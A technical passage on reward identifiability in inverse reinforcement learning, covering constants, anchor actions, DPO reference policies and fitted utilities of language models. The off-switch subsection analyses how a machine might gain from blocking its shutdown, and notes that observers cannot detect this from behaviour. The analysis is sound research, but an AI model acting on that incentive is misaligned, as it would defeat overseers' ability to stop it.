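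Economic models often include such variables. In a standard model of a firm's investment decisions, productivity rises and falls for reasons outside the firm's control. Rolland and colleagues divided the possible combinations of capital and productivity into 400 states and compared two levels of volatility. A rank of 799 would have left one free number, but the rank was 552, which leaves 248. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, and recovered all three weights exactly, with no free constant. The assumption removed the constant, because no weighted sum of those three quantities is the same in every state. A firm that also got a fixed benefit from every year in business would not fit the model.

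### Environments chosen by an experimenter

An experimenter who can design the environment can learn much more than one who must take it as it is, even from an agent that makes no mistakes. Suppose an agent likes the kitchen least and the library most, and the experimenter wants to know where the study falls between them. The agent will stay in whichever room it ends up in, and she lets it choose between going to the study for certain and an even chance of the kitchen or the library. If it chooses the study, the study's reward is at least halfway up the range, and she can next offer a three-quarters chance of the library. Each experiment halves the remaining range, so twenty narrow it by a factor of about a million.

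Amin and Singh prove that if the reward depends only on the state and the experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to recover everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal. If she has to choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the most informative one next comes close to the best possible plan.

In Amin and Singh's setting, behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every reward or, since the agent never makes mistakes, the scale of the rewards. They therefore set the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1, which turns rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They regard the difference as superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents, because both versions lead to the same behaviour in every environment with those states.

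### One environment and a stronger assumption

Observers who have only one environment can sometimes make progress by restricting the reward. If it depends only on the state, the formula must give the same reward for every action in that state. Setting the results for actions $a$ and $b$ equal gives

$$T\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,b)\big]\,v(s').$$

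The agent's preference between two actions now depends only on where they lead, so its choices reveal the values of the next states. Cao and colleagues show that the observer can recover the reward up to a constant under the same condition as for two discount factors in one environment. The data can also contradict the assumption that reward depends only on the state, since there are usually more equations than unknowns and many policies fit no such reward. But the assumption may decide in advance what the observer wanted to find out. If running is an action and being fit is a state, a state-only reward rules out that the woman enjoys running.

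The condition fails for a robot that works in a warehouse on every odd step and in a workshop on every even step. If we add 1 to the reward everywhere in the warehouse and subtract $1/\gamma$ everywhere in the workshop, the two changes cancel no matter what the robot does. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, for example, the robot gains 1 and then loses about 1.11 one step later, which is a loss of 1 after discounting. We therefore cannot tell from its choices whether it prefers warehouses to workshops.

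Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that trains one program to tell an expert's steps from a learner's, relies on the assumption that reward depends only on the state. It fits a score $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, in which $g$ is meant to be the reward and the other terms absorb any shaping. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, a page in the econirl software documentation, derives that with ideal training in a deterministic environment, $h$ equals the agent's value function plus some constant $c$, and $g$ equals the true reward plus $(1-\gamma)c$. The derivation fails if $g$ may depend on actions, transitions involve chance, the states are too poorly connected, or training stops short of the ideal solution.

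A deadline can replace a second environment. On the last step before it, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal differences in immediate reward. One step earlier, the values of the next states also matter, and the observer can work them out from the change in behaviour. If the runner knew that fitness would be worth nothing to her after Friday, her choice on Friday would show whether she liked running.

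Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which environments allow this for softmax agents where each action has a fixed result. Behaviour then reveals how the total rewards of different paths from the same start compare, and the observer needs enough different paths to calculate the reward of each step from these totals. If the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, the test is whether there is some number of steps after which it could be at any of the pairs. The robot that alternates between floors fails this test because it is never in the warehouse on an even step. Being able to stay put in just one place would be enough to pass. Kim and colleagues therefore advise letting a mouse stand still when a neuroscientist uses a maze of cheese, scents and traps to infer what it wants. The mouse must also know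 about the deadline and plan for it, which is harder to arrange.

Cao and colleagues extend the result to environments that involve chance, provided the agent has enough different actions to steer between the possible next states.

### Why the constant stays

None of these methods removes the constant. Adding $c$ to every reward adds the same amount to the value of every action. This amount is $c/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent acts forever, or $c(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$ if it has exactly $n$ steps left. The amount differs between environments, but it cancels when the agent compares actions within any one of them, so observing more environments does not help determine $c$. Cao and colleagues conclude that an observer cannot determine the constant without directly observing the agent's reward or value in at least one state.

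The argument depends on the agent having no control over how many times it receives the constant. Suppose an agent receives $c$ at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, in a place it cannot leave. Staying is worth $c+0.9c+0.81c+\dots=10c$. The agent behaves the same way whether $c$ is 1 or −1, because nothing it does affects these rewards. Now suppose it becomes able to leave, and leaving is worth 0. If $c=1$, staying is worth 10, so the agent stays. If $c=-1$, staying is worth −10, so it leaves at once. An observer could not have predicted which it would do from its behaviour before it was able to leave.

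This is compatible with Amin and Singh's claim that the constant is superficial, because they add it to every state. If the agent also received $c$ per step outside, leaving would be worth $10c$ and the constant would cancel again. The constant matters here because it shifts every other value while the value of leaving stays at 0. Whether leaving should be valued at 0 is a separate question.

### Tasks of variable length and off switches

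Most tasks end when the agent finishes them, so the agent has some control over how many times it collects a per-step reward. Suppose a robot can reach its charger in two steps or in ten, and the task ends there with a reward of 5 on the last step. If the other steps earn nothing and the discount factor is 0.9, the short route is worth 4.5 and the long one 1.9. Adding 1 to the reward for every step raises these values to 6.4 and 8.5, so the robot takes the long route. An observer who had watched the robot only on tasks of fixed length could not tell which of the two reward functions it had.

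Being switched off also ends the sequence. If a machine has a 5% chance of being switched off after every step, whatever it does, and being off is worth 0, the effect on its choices is the same as lowering its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.855. The constant still cancels, so an observer could watch a thousand such machines without learning whether any of them would avoid being switched off. The constant matters once the machine can change that chance. Blocking the switch for good would change the value of carrying on from $6.9c$ to $10c$, which is a gain if $c$ is positive and a loss if it is negative.

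The same problem arises if an engineer trains a new machine on the recovered reward. The engineer's method has to output some constant, and if the original agent never had an exit, the method determines which one. For example, the myopic reward $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$ is never positive, because a probability is at most 1. A machine that maximised only this reward would gain nothing by turning down an exit worth 0.

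### A bonus that nobody intended

This problem arose in practice in *adversarial imitation learning*, where a program called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's steps from a learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step is the expert's. Two common choices of reward were $-\log(1-D)$ and $\log D$. Both rise with $D$, but the first is always positive and the second always negative. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that existing methods implicitly gave zero reward after a task ended. The first formula therefore rewarded the learner for continuing and the second for stopping, regardless of what the expert had done.

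Their simplest example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A learner could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both cases, so the best possible discriminator gives it $D=1/2$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the learner's, so it gets $D=2/3$. The expert never moves back, so that step gets $D=0$. Under the first formula, the rewards for these three moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0, respectively. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path has a total discounted reward of 1.78 and the path with the loop has 2.44, so the learner gets more reward by looping than by copying the expert.

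In some tasks the accidental bonus helps. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards it for every step it stays upright. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that had learned nothing and always gave $D=1/2$, so the learner received 0.69 per step whatever it did. The learner scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and more than a learner that directly copied the expert's actions. A good score on such a task is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered anything about the expert's goal.

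The opposite happened with a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People demonstrated the tasks in virtual reality, but with the always-positive formula the learner completely failed to reproduce their behaviour, even with 600 demonstrations. A third formula, $\log D-\log(1-D)$, can give positive or negative rewards. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily recognises the learner's steps, so most rewards are negative and the learner tends to end the task early.

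Kostrikov and colleagues solved the problem by treating the end of a task as a state in which the agent remains, and learning a reward for that state from the demonstrations too. Their algorithm then quickly learned to imitate the people on the arm tasks. It could learn the end state's reward only because the expert's behaviour affected when the task ended. Demonstrations of a fixed-length task would contain no information about that reward.

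In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) explicitly fix the average reward in every state under a chosen policy before they estimate anything. One common version sets the reward of a particular action to zero in every state. Such an assumption is called a *normalisation*. It selects one of the rewards that fit the data, although the data do not support that choice over the alternatives.

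### Which predictions survive

Economists use "counterfactual" to mean a prediction about behaviour after a change. In *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2015), Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues studied which counterfactuals the data determine. They started from the point that an economist may be able to predict behaviour without recovering the payoffs.

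The simplest case is a known payment for certain actions in an otherwise unchanged environment. If two rewards differ only by shaping, adding the same payment to both leaves that difference unchanged, so they predict the same response. In the two-state example, a subsidy of 1 for moving from state 1 to state 2 would raise the frequency of that move from 50% to 63%, and of the move back from 50% to 61%, for both the agent that wants nothing and the one that dislikes entering state 2. An economist could likewise predict the effect of a subsidy for replacing bus engines if she knew how much the maintenance manager valued the money.

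Changes to the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more likely to make an inferred reward produce the wrong policy, because shaping in the old environment is generally not shaping in the new one. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits an expert's behaviour in two environments leads to the right policy in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would not narrow down the reward any further.

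An observer can pass this test without knowing the reward. Rolland and colleagues added wind to a grid, which pushed the agent one square after each move. The agent cannot affect the wind, so no number of experts could identify its reward. But after watching four experts in different wind conditions, they could train an agent to act optimally under any other distribution of winds. In the investment model, observing the firm at volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict its behaviour at 0.6, even though 248 numbers remained free.

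The test assumes the observer knows the policies exactly. In 2024 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that a yes-or-no test of this kind cannot guarantee successful transfer when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. They proposed a graded measure of how much two environments differ.

If the ambiguity does affect the prediction, the prediction depends on the normalisation. Suppose an observer of the two-state agent at a discount factor of 0.9 assumes that staying is worth 0 in both states. The only reward that fits is then zero everywhere, so the observer predicts that the agent will still choose each state half the time at a discount factor of 0.5. In fact, it will choose state 1 with probability 0.98. Staying in state 2 is really worth 1. The assumption was off by only that much, but at a discount factor of 0.9 an extra 1 per step adds up to 10, which was enough to offset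 a reward of −9 for entering the state.

Hao and colleagues address a different source of error. The usual approach estimates the reward in the old environment, then treats that estimate as exact when solving the new one, so errors from the first stage carry over. They solve both problems together, which removes the main effect of one type of first-stage error. A simulation of sepsis treatment supported their analysis. With unlimited data the two approaches give the same answer, so the joint approach makes better use of limited data but does not correct a wrong normalisation.

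Other agents can be the part of the environment that changes. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026), a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds by softmax choice, as poachers might respond to a pattern of ranger patrols. The follower's response depends only on its average reward under that pattern. If rangers visit the north of a park half the time, poachers who get 5 there when the rangers are away and −5 when they are present average 0, the same as poachers who get nothing either way. The two groups behave identically under this pattern, but would behave differently if the rangers stopped visiting the north. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching a single fixed pattern can leave the leader with a poor strategy however much data it collects. Their method varies the patrols to learn the parts of the follower's reward that affect the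 leader's decision. Quadrupling the observations then roughly halves the guaranteed limit on the leader's loss, and they show that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

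## Reference points and why none may be neutral

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so an observer who wants to single one out has to choose a zero point. Economists usually set the reward of one action in each state to zero. This *anchor action* might be leaving a market, buying nothing or replacing an engine.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Kang proves, following Magnac and Thesmar, that this assumption is enough to recover every other reward. For a softmax agent, putting a reward of zero for the anchor action $a_0$ into the formula for the reward gives

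$$V(s)=-T\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

The observer knows everything here except $V$, and discounting again ensures a single solution. Putting $V$ back into the formula gives the rewards of all the other actions. The term $-T\log\pi(a_0\mid s)$ is large when the agent rarely takes the anchor action. A state therefore gets a high value if the agent usually finds something better to do there, or if the anchor action leads to other such states.

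A simplified version of Rust's bus engines shows how much the inferred rewards depend on the choice of anchor. An engine is either new or worn. Whichever the manager has, keeping it leaves her with a worn engine next period, and replacing it gives her a new one. She replaces new engines 5% of the time and worn ones 50% of the time, with $T=1$ and a discount factor of 0.9. If the reward for replacing is 0 in both states, the equation for a new engine is $V=3.00+0.9V$, so its value is about 30. The value of a worn engine is $0.69+0.9\times29.96=27.65$, and the reward for keeping a new engine is $-0.05+29.96-0.9\times27.65=5.02$. The table gives the results for this assumption and three others.

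| Assumption | Keep new | Replace new | Keep worn | Replace worn | Predicted replacement of worn engines if new ones stop wearing out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing is worth 0 | 5.02 | 0 | 2.07 | 0 | 91% |
| Keeping is worth 0 | 0 | −2.37 | 0 | 0.58 | 24% |
| The two actions average 0 | 1.85 | −1.85 | 0.37 | −0.37 | 73% |
| Every state has a value of 0 | −0.05 | −3.00 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 50% |

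All four rows fit the 5% and the 50% exactly, but they give the manager different motives. In the first row, she profits from every engine she runs, and most from new ones. In the second, she likes replacing worn engines for its own sake. These motives would lead to different choices if a manufacturer started selling engines that never wear out. The first manager would hurry to get one, while the second would hold back because she would never get to replace it. The last row is the myopic reward, under which a change in how engines wear would not affect her choices.

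Kang calls the anchor assumption "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too and predictions may fail, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. These statements are compatible. Any softmax policy fits some reward with the chosen anchor at zero, so the assumption does not limit the behaviour that the model can describe. But it can still be badly wrong about what the manager wants, and nobody could detect the error from her record.

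### Fixing an average

Instead of the reward of one action, an observer can fix the average reward of several. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, choose a reference policy $\nu$ and assume that its average reward in each state is a known number $g(s)$:

$$\sum_a\nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=g(s).$$

They prove that exactly one reward fits both this assumption and the agent's behaviour. If $\nu$ always takes the same action in a given state, that action is the anchor. *Deep PQR* (Geng et al., 2020) uses an anchor of this kind. If $\nu$ chooses at random and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero, as in the third row of the table.

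Setting $g$ to zero everywhere is a strong assumption. If the average reward is zero at every step, then following $\nu$ forever is worth zero from any starting point, so the observer has assumed that the agent would value following this policy equally wherever it began. Mathematically, $\nu$ can be any policy, including the agent's own. In that case, the agent earns zero reward on average in every state, even if it seems to be doing well.

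Sometimes the observer can measure $g$. If a company experimented with random actions and recorded the rewards, van der Laan and colleagues can use the average of those rewards. The zero then comes from data, although not from data about the agent's choices. Two recent accounts of Rust's bus study, the field's founding example, differ about which number the economist assumes and which one is estimated from data. Van der Laan and colleagues describe the replacement cost as something economists estimate under a zero-reward normalisation, whereas Kang treats that cost as a known part of the model.

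Adam Gleave and colleagues used a reference distribution for another purpose in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They wanted to measure how far apart two reward functions are without training an agent on each. Two rewards that differ only by shaping should count as the same, so they first put every reward into a standard form:

$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma\,r(S,A,S')\big].$$

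Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently from distributions that the researcher chooses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward changes the average by the opposite amount, so the standard form stays the same. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it either. Their method, EPIC, then compares two standard forms by how closely they correlate, which also removes differences of scale.

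EPIC's standard form makes the average reward from every state zero, which is nearly the same assumption van der Laan and colleagues make. The main difference is that EPIC draws the next state from the chosen distribution rather than from the environment, so it can average over steps that never happen, such as a car jumping from a garage to a motorway. The artificial zero does little harm when comparing two rewards, because EPIC treats both the same way. But the measured distance depends on the distribution, so researchers who disagree about where an agent will go can also disagree about how similar two rewards are.

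### Using another policy as the reference

A reference policy plays a larger role in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training language models that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model is a policy that gives the probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response that of the action. Training starts from an existing model, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and aims for a high reward without moving too far from it:

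$$\max_\pi\ \sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero if the two are the same and positive otherwise. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this difference is penalised, and has the same role as $T$ in softmax choice.

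To find the best policy, multiply each reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

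To check that $\pi^*$ really is the best policy, put this expression for $r$ back into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}.$$

The policy cannot affect $Z(x)$. The remaining term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence with a minus sign, so it is highest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$.

The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the usual free number for each state. The training data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. DPO assumes that the probability of preferring one response follows the softmax rule for the two rewards. That probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Researchers can therefore train the model directly on the preferences, without first training a separate reward model.

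Unlike $Z(x)$, the reference does not cancel. For two responses A and B to the same prompt,

$$r(A)-r(B)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right].$$

Suppose a policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, with $\beta=1$. Against a 50/50 reference, A is worth 0.41 more than B. Against an 80/20 reference, B is worth 0.98 more than A, because the policy gives B twice as often as the reference does. Against a 60/40 reference, A and B are worth the same. An observer can get any difference in worth from the same policy by choosing the reference.

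Changing the reference policy changes the inferred differences in $Q$, whereas changing the anchor moves rewards around but leaves those differences the same. The reference policy is a claim about the planner, because it specifies how the agent would behave if it had no preference. Ordinary softmax choice assumes that such an agent would pick every action equally often. For the robot that turned left on 88% of its visits out of habit, the reference is 88% left and 12% right, and relative to that reference it has no preference between the rooms.

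If the reference has a goal, the comparison gives only the difference between the two goals. If both policies follow the softmax rule for a single choice, with rewards $r$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ and temperature $\beta$, then $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $r-r_{\text{ref}}$ plus a constant. For example, if we compare a polite model with a more polite one, the inferred reward will favour rudeness.

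### What changes when the reference changes

Tests on language models show the same reversal. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. On pairs held back from training, the model favoured the better answer 71.8% of the time when measured by reward relative to the reference, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when measured by which answer it was more likely to give. The trained model and the answers were the same under both measures. The untrained model was more likely to give the better answer in only 43.5% of pairs, so training had moved it in the right direction, but often not far enough to make the better answer the more likely one.

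Those figures are for $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.005$, where the penalty for moving away from the reference is much smaller, they were 76.6% and 70.4%. An observer who sees only the trained model's answers can't tell whether it has learned to prefer good answers without knowing what it was like before training.

Liu and colleagues also varied the reference model used in training. Their main experiments followed the usual practice of using the model itself before training, but they also tried two stronger models. The scores below are from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, and they are corrected for length. Each is the best result over several values of $\beta$.

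| Model | Before training | Itself as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.57 | 16.25 | 20.25 | 15.37 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50 | 10.46 | 7.85 | 11.17 |

The same preference data produced quite different models depending on the reference model. A stronger Mistral model was the best reference for Mistral 7B and the worst for Tulu 2, which scored lower after training than before. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reference must resemble the model being trained. The scores measure the quality of the answers, so they are evidence that the reference affects what a model learns, but not of which reference comes closest to what people want.

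Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, objected to the usual reference because it is the model that training is supposed to improve. They instead used the unknown policy behind the preferred responses, and penalised responses that the policy behind the rejected ones was likely to give. They had access to neither policy, so they trained a second model to tell preferred responses from rejected ones and used its outputs to calculate the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. On AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B won 38.1% of comparisons after this training and 22.7% after DPO. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the length-corrected score fell from 15.1% to 12.9%. Jang and colleagues changed the reward as well as the reference, so the results do not isolate the effect of either.

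The reference can also limit which goals the method can express. The formula gives every policy an implicit reward, and a model with limited flexibility can reach only some policies from its starting point. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that if the true reward is not among the implicit rewards of those policies, DPO finds the best available policy only by luck. Suppose there are three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference gives each a third of the time. The model has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and gives the responses with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It should lower $\theta$ to favour the second response. But if 50 out of 60 comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to 0.4 to fit them, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.90. If each pair is compared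 equally often, $\theta$ goes to −0.43 and the average reward rises to 1.17. The proposed repair adds adjustable numbers to the implicit reward, so that it can fit the comparisons without the policy having to change to match.

### Counting the options

Using no reference, or one that treats all options alike, might seem fairer. The two are equivalent because, if $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for every response, $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a constant and can be absorbed into the term that depends only on the prompt. Liu and colleagues prove that training without a reference corresponds to the objective with a bonus for unpredictability, which leads to ordinary softmax choice.

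A uniform reference still depends on how the observer counts the options. Suppose an agent chooses A 40% of the time and each of two variants of B 30% of the time. If we count the variants as one option, the reference probability of each option is 50%. The agent chooses B 60% of the time, so it favours B over A by 0.41 at $\beta=1$. If we count the variants separately, the reference probability of each option is 33%. The agent chooses A more often than that and each variant less often, so it favours A over either variant by 0.29.

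In a version of this puzzle known to economists, a commuter chooses between a car, a red bus and a blue bus. The commuter has three options if the colour of the bus matters to them and two if it doesn't, as seems right for most commuters. But the observer is trying to find out what the commuter cares about, so they would already need to know part of the answer to count the options correctly. The choice of a programming language raises a similar problem for measures of simplicity.

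A uniform reference over all possible text strings gives almost all its weight to the longest ones, because a model can write "yes" in a few ways and a long explanation in astronomically many. Measured against that reference, a model that usually answers briefly would seem to have an enormous preference for brevity. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B without a reference, its answers were about twice as long as with one. They attribute the extra length to how the model handled the end-of-response marker, and did not test whether the number of possible long strings was the cause.

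### What a neutral reference would have to be

A *neutral reference* is an option, policy or goal whose value an observer can set to zero without prejudging what the agent wants. The examples suggest three requirements.

An anchor action fixes the free number only in states where the agent can take it. If a worker can resign on weekdays but not at weekends, an observer who sets the value of resigning to zero needs another assumption for Saturday and Sunday, or a way to link those days to weekdays.

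Setting an action's value to zero in two states also assumes that the action is worth the same in both. Choices within each state cannot test this assumption, and it can be false. For example, leaving a party is worth less when it is raining, and resigning is worth less in a recession. Savage's theory makes a similar assumption about acts that give the same prize whatever happens.

Finally, a neutral reference point must not itself be the product of a goal. This rules out most policies that an observer could use in practice. The reference in DPO is usually a model that engineers have already trained to imitate helpful answers. A typical shopper wants things too, so comparing someone with a typical shopper shows only how their tastes differ. Random behaviour has no goal behind it, but defining it requires a count of the options. Doing nothing can be a drastic choice, as it is for a driver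 on a motorway who does nothing with the steering wheel.

A reference point that is both widely available and similar in value across states is hard to find. An agent can almost always do nothing, but the value of doing nothing varies greatly between states. A fixed payment might be worth about the same in many states, but most environments do not offer one.

### The argument that there may be none

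The case against any neutral reference point starts from the claim that behaviour determines only differences in value. To turn differences into levels, an observer has to set the value of something to zero. Observers who choose different zeros will attribute different goals to the agent, and its behaviour is equally consistent with all of them. So behaviour cannot show that a particular zero is neutral.

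The behaviour of softmax agents provably reveals only differences in value, and watching an agent in more environments still leaves an additive constant unknown. Letting the agent leave does not determine that constant, because its choices reveal only whether staying is worth more than leaving. That comparison gives the absolute value of staying only if leaving is worth zero.

The claim that an observer must assume a zero for reward is less secure, because the observer could measure one, as Cao and colleagues allow. A firm's accounts may record what it earned in a year when it sold nothing. For people, the evidence might be what they say about their feelings, or a recording of brain activity. The observer then has to assume that the measurement tracks reward and that zero on the measurement corresponds to zero reward. Both assumptions need support from evidence other than the agent's choices.

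Rewards with different zeros could plausibly express the same goal, like Amin and Singh's dollars and cents, if they differ by a constant that applies everywhere, including after leaving. But the bus manager's possible rewards lead to predictions of 24% and 91%, so they don't plausibly express the same goal.

That example also shows where the argument is weakest. If engines that never wear out go on sale, the manager's behaviour will rule out at least three of the four rows. In this small model, behaviour in the second environment would determine everything but a constant. The observer can therefore use behaviour to distinguish between many of the zeros that were equally good before, if the manager's tastes stay the same and the observer is right about her discount factor and temperature. A default such as a habit of turning left is harder to test. Swapping the contents of the two rooms reveals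 the habit only if the observer knows that the habit depends on the direction and the preference depends on the contents.

The argument is therefore strongest for the final constant and the reference policy. A neutral reference might still exist, since an agent might really value some state of affairs at zero, but the argument shows that an observer could not recognise that state from behaviour alone.

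### Natural zeros, and questions that need none

Van der Laan and colleagues point out that knowledge of the subject can guide the choice of reference point, and that it may be reasonable to give an outside option an immediate reward of zero. A firm that has closed down makes no sales and pays no wages, so its zero profit is a fact rather than a convention. But the value of closing also includes what happens afterwards, such as the owner of a closed restaurant opening another or retiring.

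If leaving has the same value in every state, an observer can be wrong about that value and still predict correctly when the agent will leave. Suppose leaving is worth 5 and the observer sets it to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step spent inside will seem to be worth 0.5 less than it is, because staying for one more step only postpones the 5, which reduces its present value by 0.5. The agent will therefore seem to like its situation less than it does. The prediction is still correct because it depends only on how staying compares with leaving, whether or not leaving is neutral in any deeper sense.

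Many other questions also need only differences. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the myopic reward $T\log\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the right difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. Switching between rewards that fit the behaviour changes the value of every policy by the same amount, which cancels when we compare policies. For the bus manager with a worn engine, never replacing the engine is worth 20.7 more than replacing it every period, whichever row of the table we use (leaving out the hidden payoffs). An economist can therefore work out which of two maintenance policies is better, and by how much, without solving the problem of the zero.

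They show that the same holds when an option disappears, such as when a hospital withdraws a treatment or a website stops offering a product. Every reward that fits the old choices predicts the same new ones. If the bus company banned replacing new engines, all four rows would predict that the manager replaces worn ones 49% of the time instead of 50%. Adding an option is different, because the old choices contain no information about its reward.

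Some questions concern an agent's level of wellbeing and do not reduce to differences between its available options. Examples are whether a person enjoys her life or merely prefers it to her alternatives, and whether one agent is better off than another.

### Zero points in utilities fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of described outcomes, then fitted a utility to each outcome. The fitting method treats each choice as a comparison of two noisy utilities, so here too, adding the same constant to every utility would leave the predicted choices unchanged.

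One convention is to make the utilities average zero, but then a negative utility means only that an outcome is worse than the average of the list. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of −3, 0 and 3. If the researcher adds a disaster that is 20 worse than the middle one, the average falls by 5, and the same three outcomes now have utilities of 2, 5 and 8. The first outcome now seems good instead of bad, even though the model's preferences haven't changed.

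A researcher could instead include "nothing changes" in the list and measure everything relative to it, which makes the status quo the reference point. This convention is clear, but the model has to interpret the phrase, and "nothing changes" is not obviously neutral if the world is already getting better or worse.

Choices that include bundles can be used to calculate a zero. Suppose the fitted utilities are 4 for X, 3 for Y and 5 for getting both. If the value of both is the sum of their separate values, each fitted number must be too high by $4+3-5=2$. The corrected utilities are 2, 1 and 3, so X and Y are both good. If the bundle's fitted utility were only 2, the corrected utilities would be −1, −2 and −3, and both would be bad. Skalse and colleagues' comparisons of fragments of different lengths also fix the zero, because a fragment's total reward is the sum of the rewards of its parts.

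The calculation fails if the value of a bundle is not the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose two cures for the same disease are each worth 10, and having both is also worth 10 because the second adds nothing. The method subtracts 10 from everything, which makes curing the disease worth zero. A researcher can test for such failures by checking whether many different bundles imply the same zero. Even if they do, that zero is the value of receiving nothing, and a model may interpret "nothing" as the world staying as it is or as the conversation ending.

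## How beliefs and goals can be exchanged for one another

The calculations so far assumed that the observer knows what the agent believes. If the observer has to infer the beliefs as well, a change in the beliefs can offset a change in the goal and leave the behaviour the same, even for an agent that makes no mistakes.

### A bet on the weather

Tomorrow will be either rainy or sunny, and a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $2 if it is sunny. If a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather, she must think rain is twice as likely as sun, which gives rain a probability of 2/3. If a dollar is instead worth twice as much to her in the rain, because she needs a taxi, she must think rain and sun are equally likely.

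| Explanation | Value of $1 if it rains | Value of $2 if it is sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Rain has probability 2/3, and a dollar is always worth 1 | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 |
| Rain has probability 1/2, and a dollar is worth 2 in the rain and 1 in the sun | 1/2 × 2 = 1 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |

Offering her other tickets will not show which explanation is right. Every possible ticket is worth 1.5 times as much to her under the second explanation as under the first, so she would rank the tickets in the same order under both.

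The same exchange works for any number of states. Let $p(s)$ be the agent's probability for state $s$, and let $u_s(x)$ be the utility of prize $x$ in that state. The subscript allows for *state-dependent utility*, in which the same prize is worth different amounts in different states. An act that gives prize $x_s$ in state $s$ has the value $\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(x_s)$. Now choose any positive number $k(s)$ and any number $c(s)$ for each state, and define

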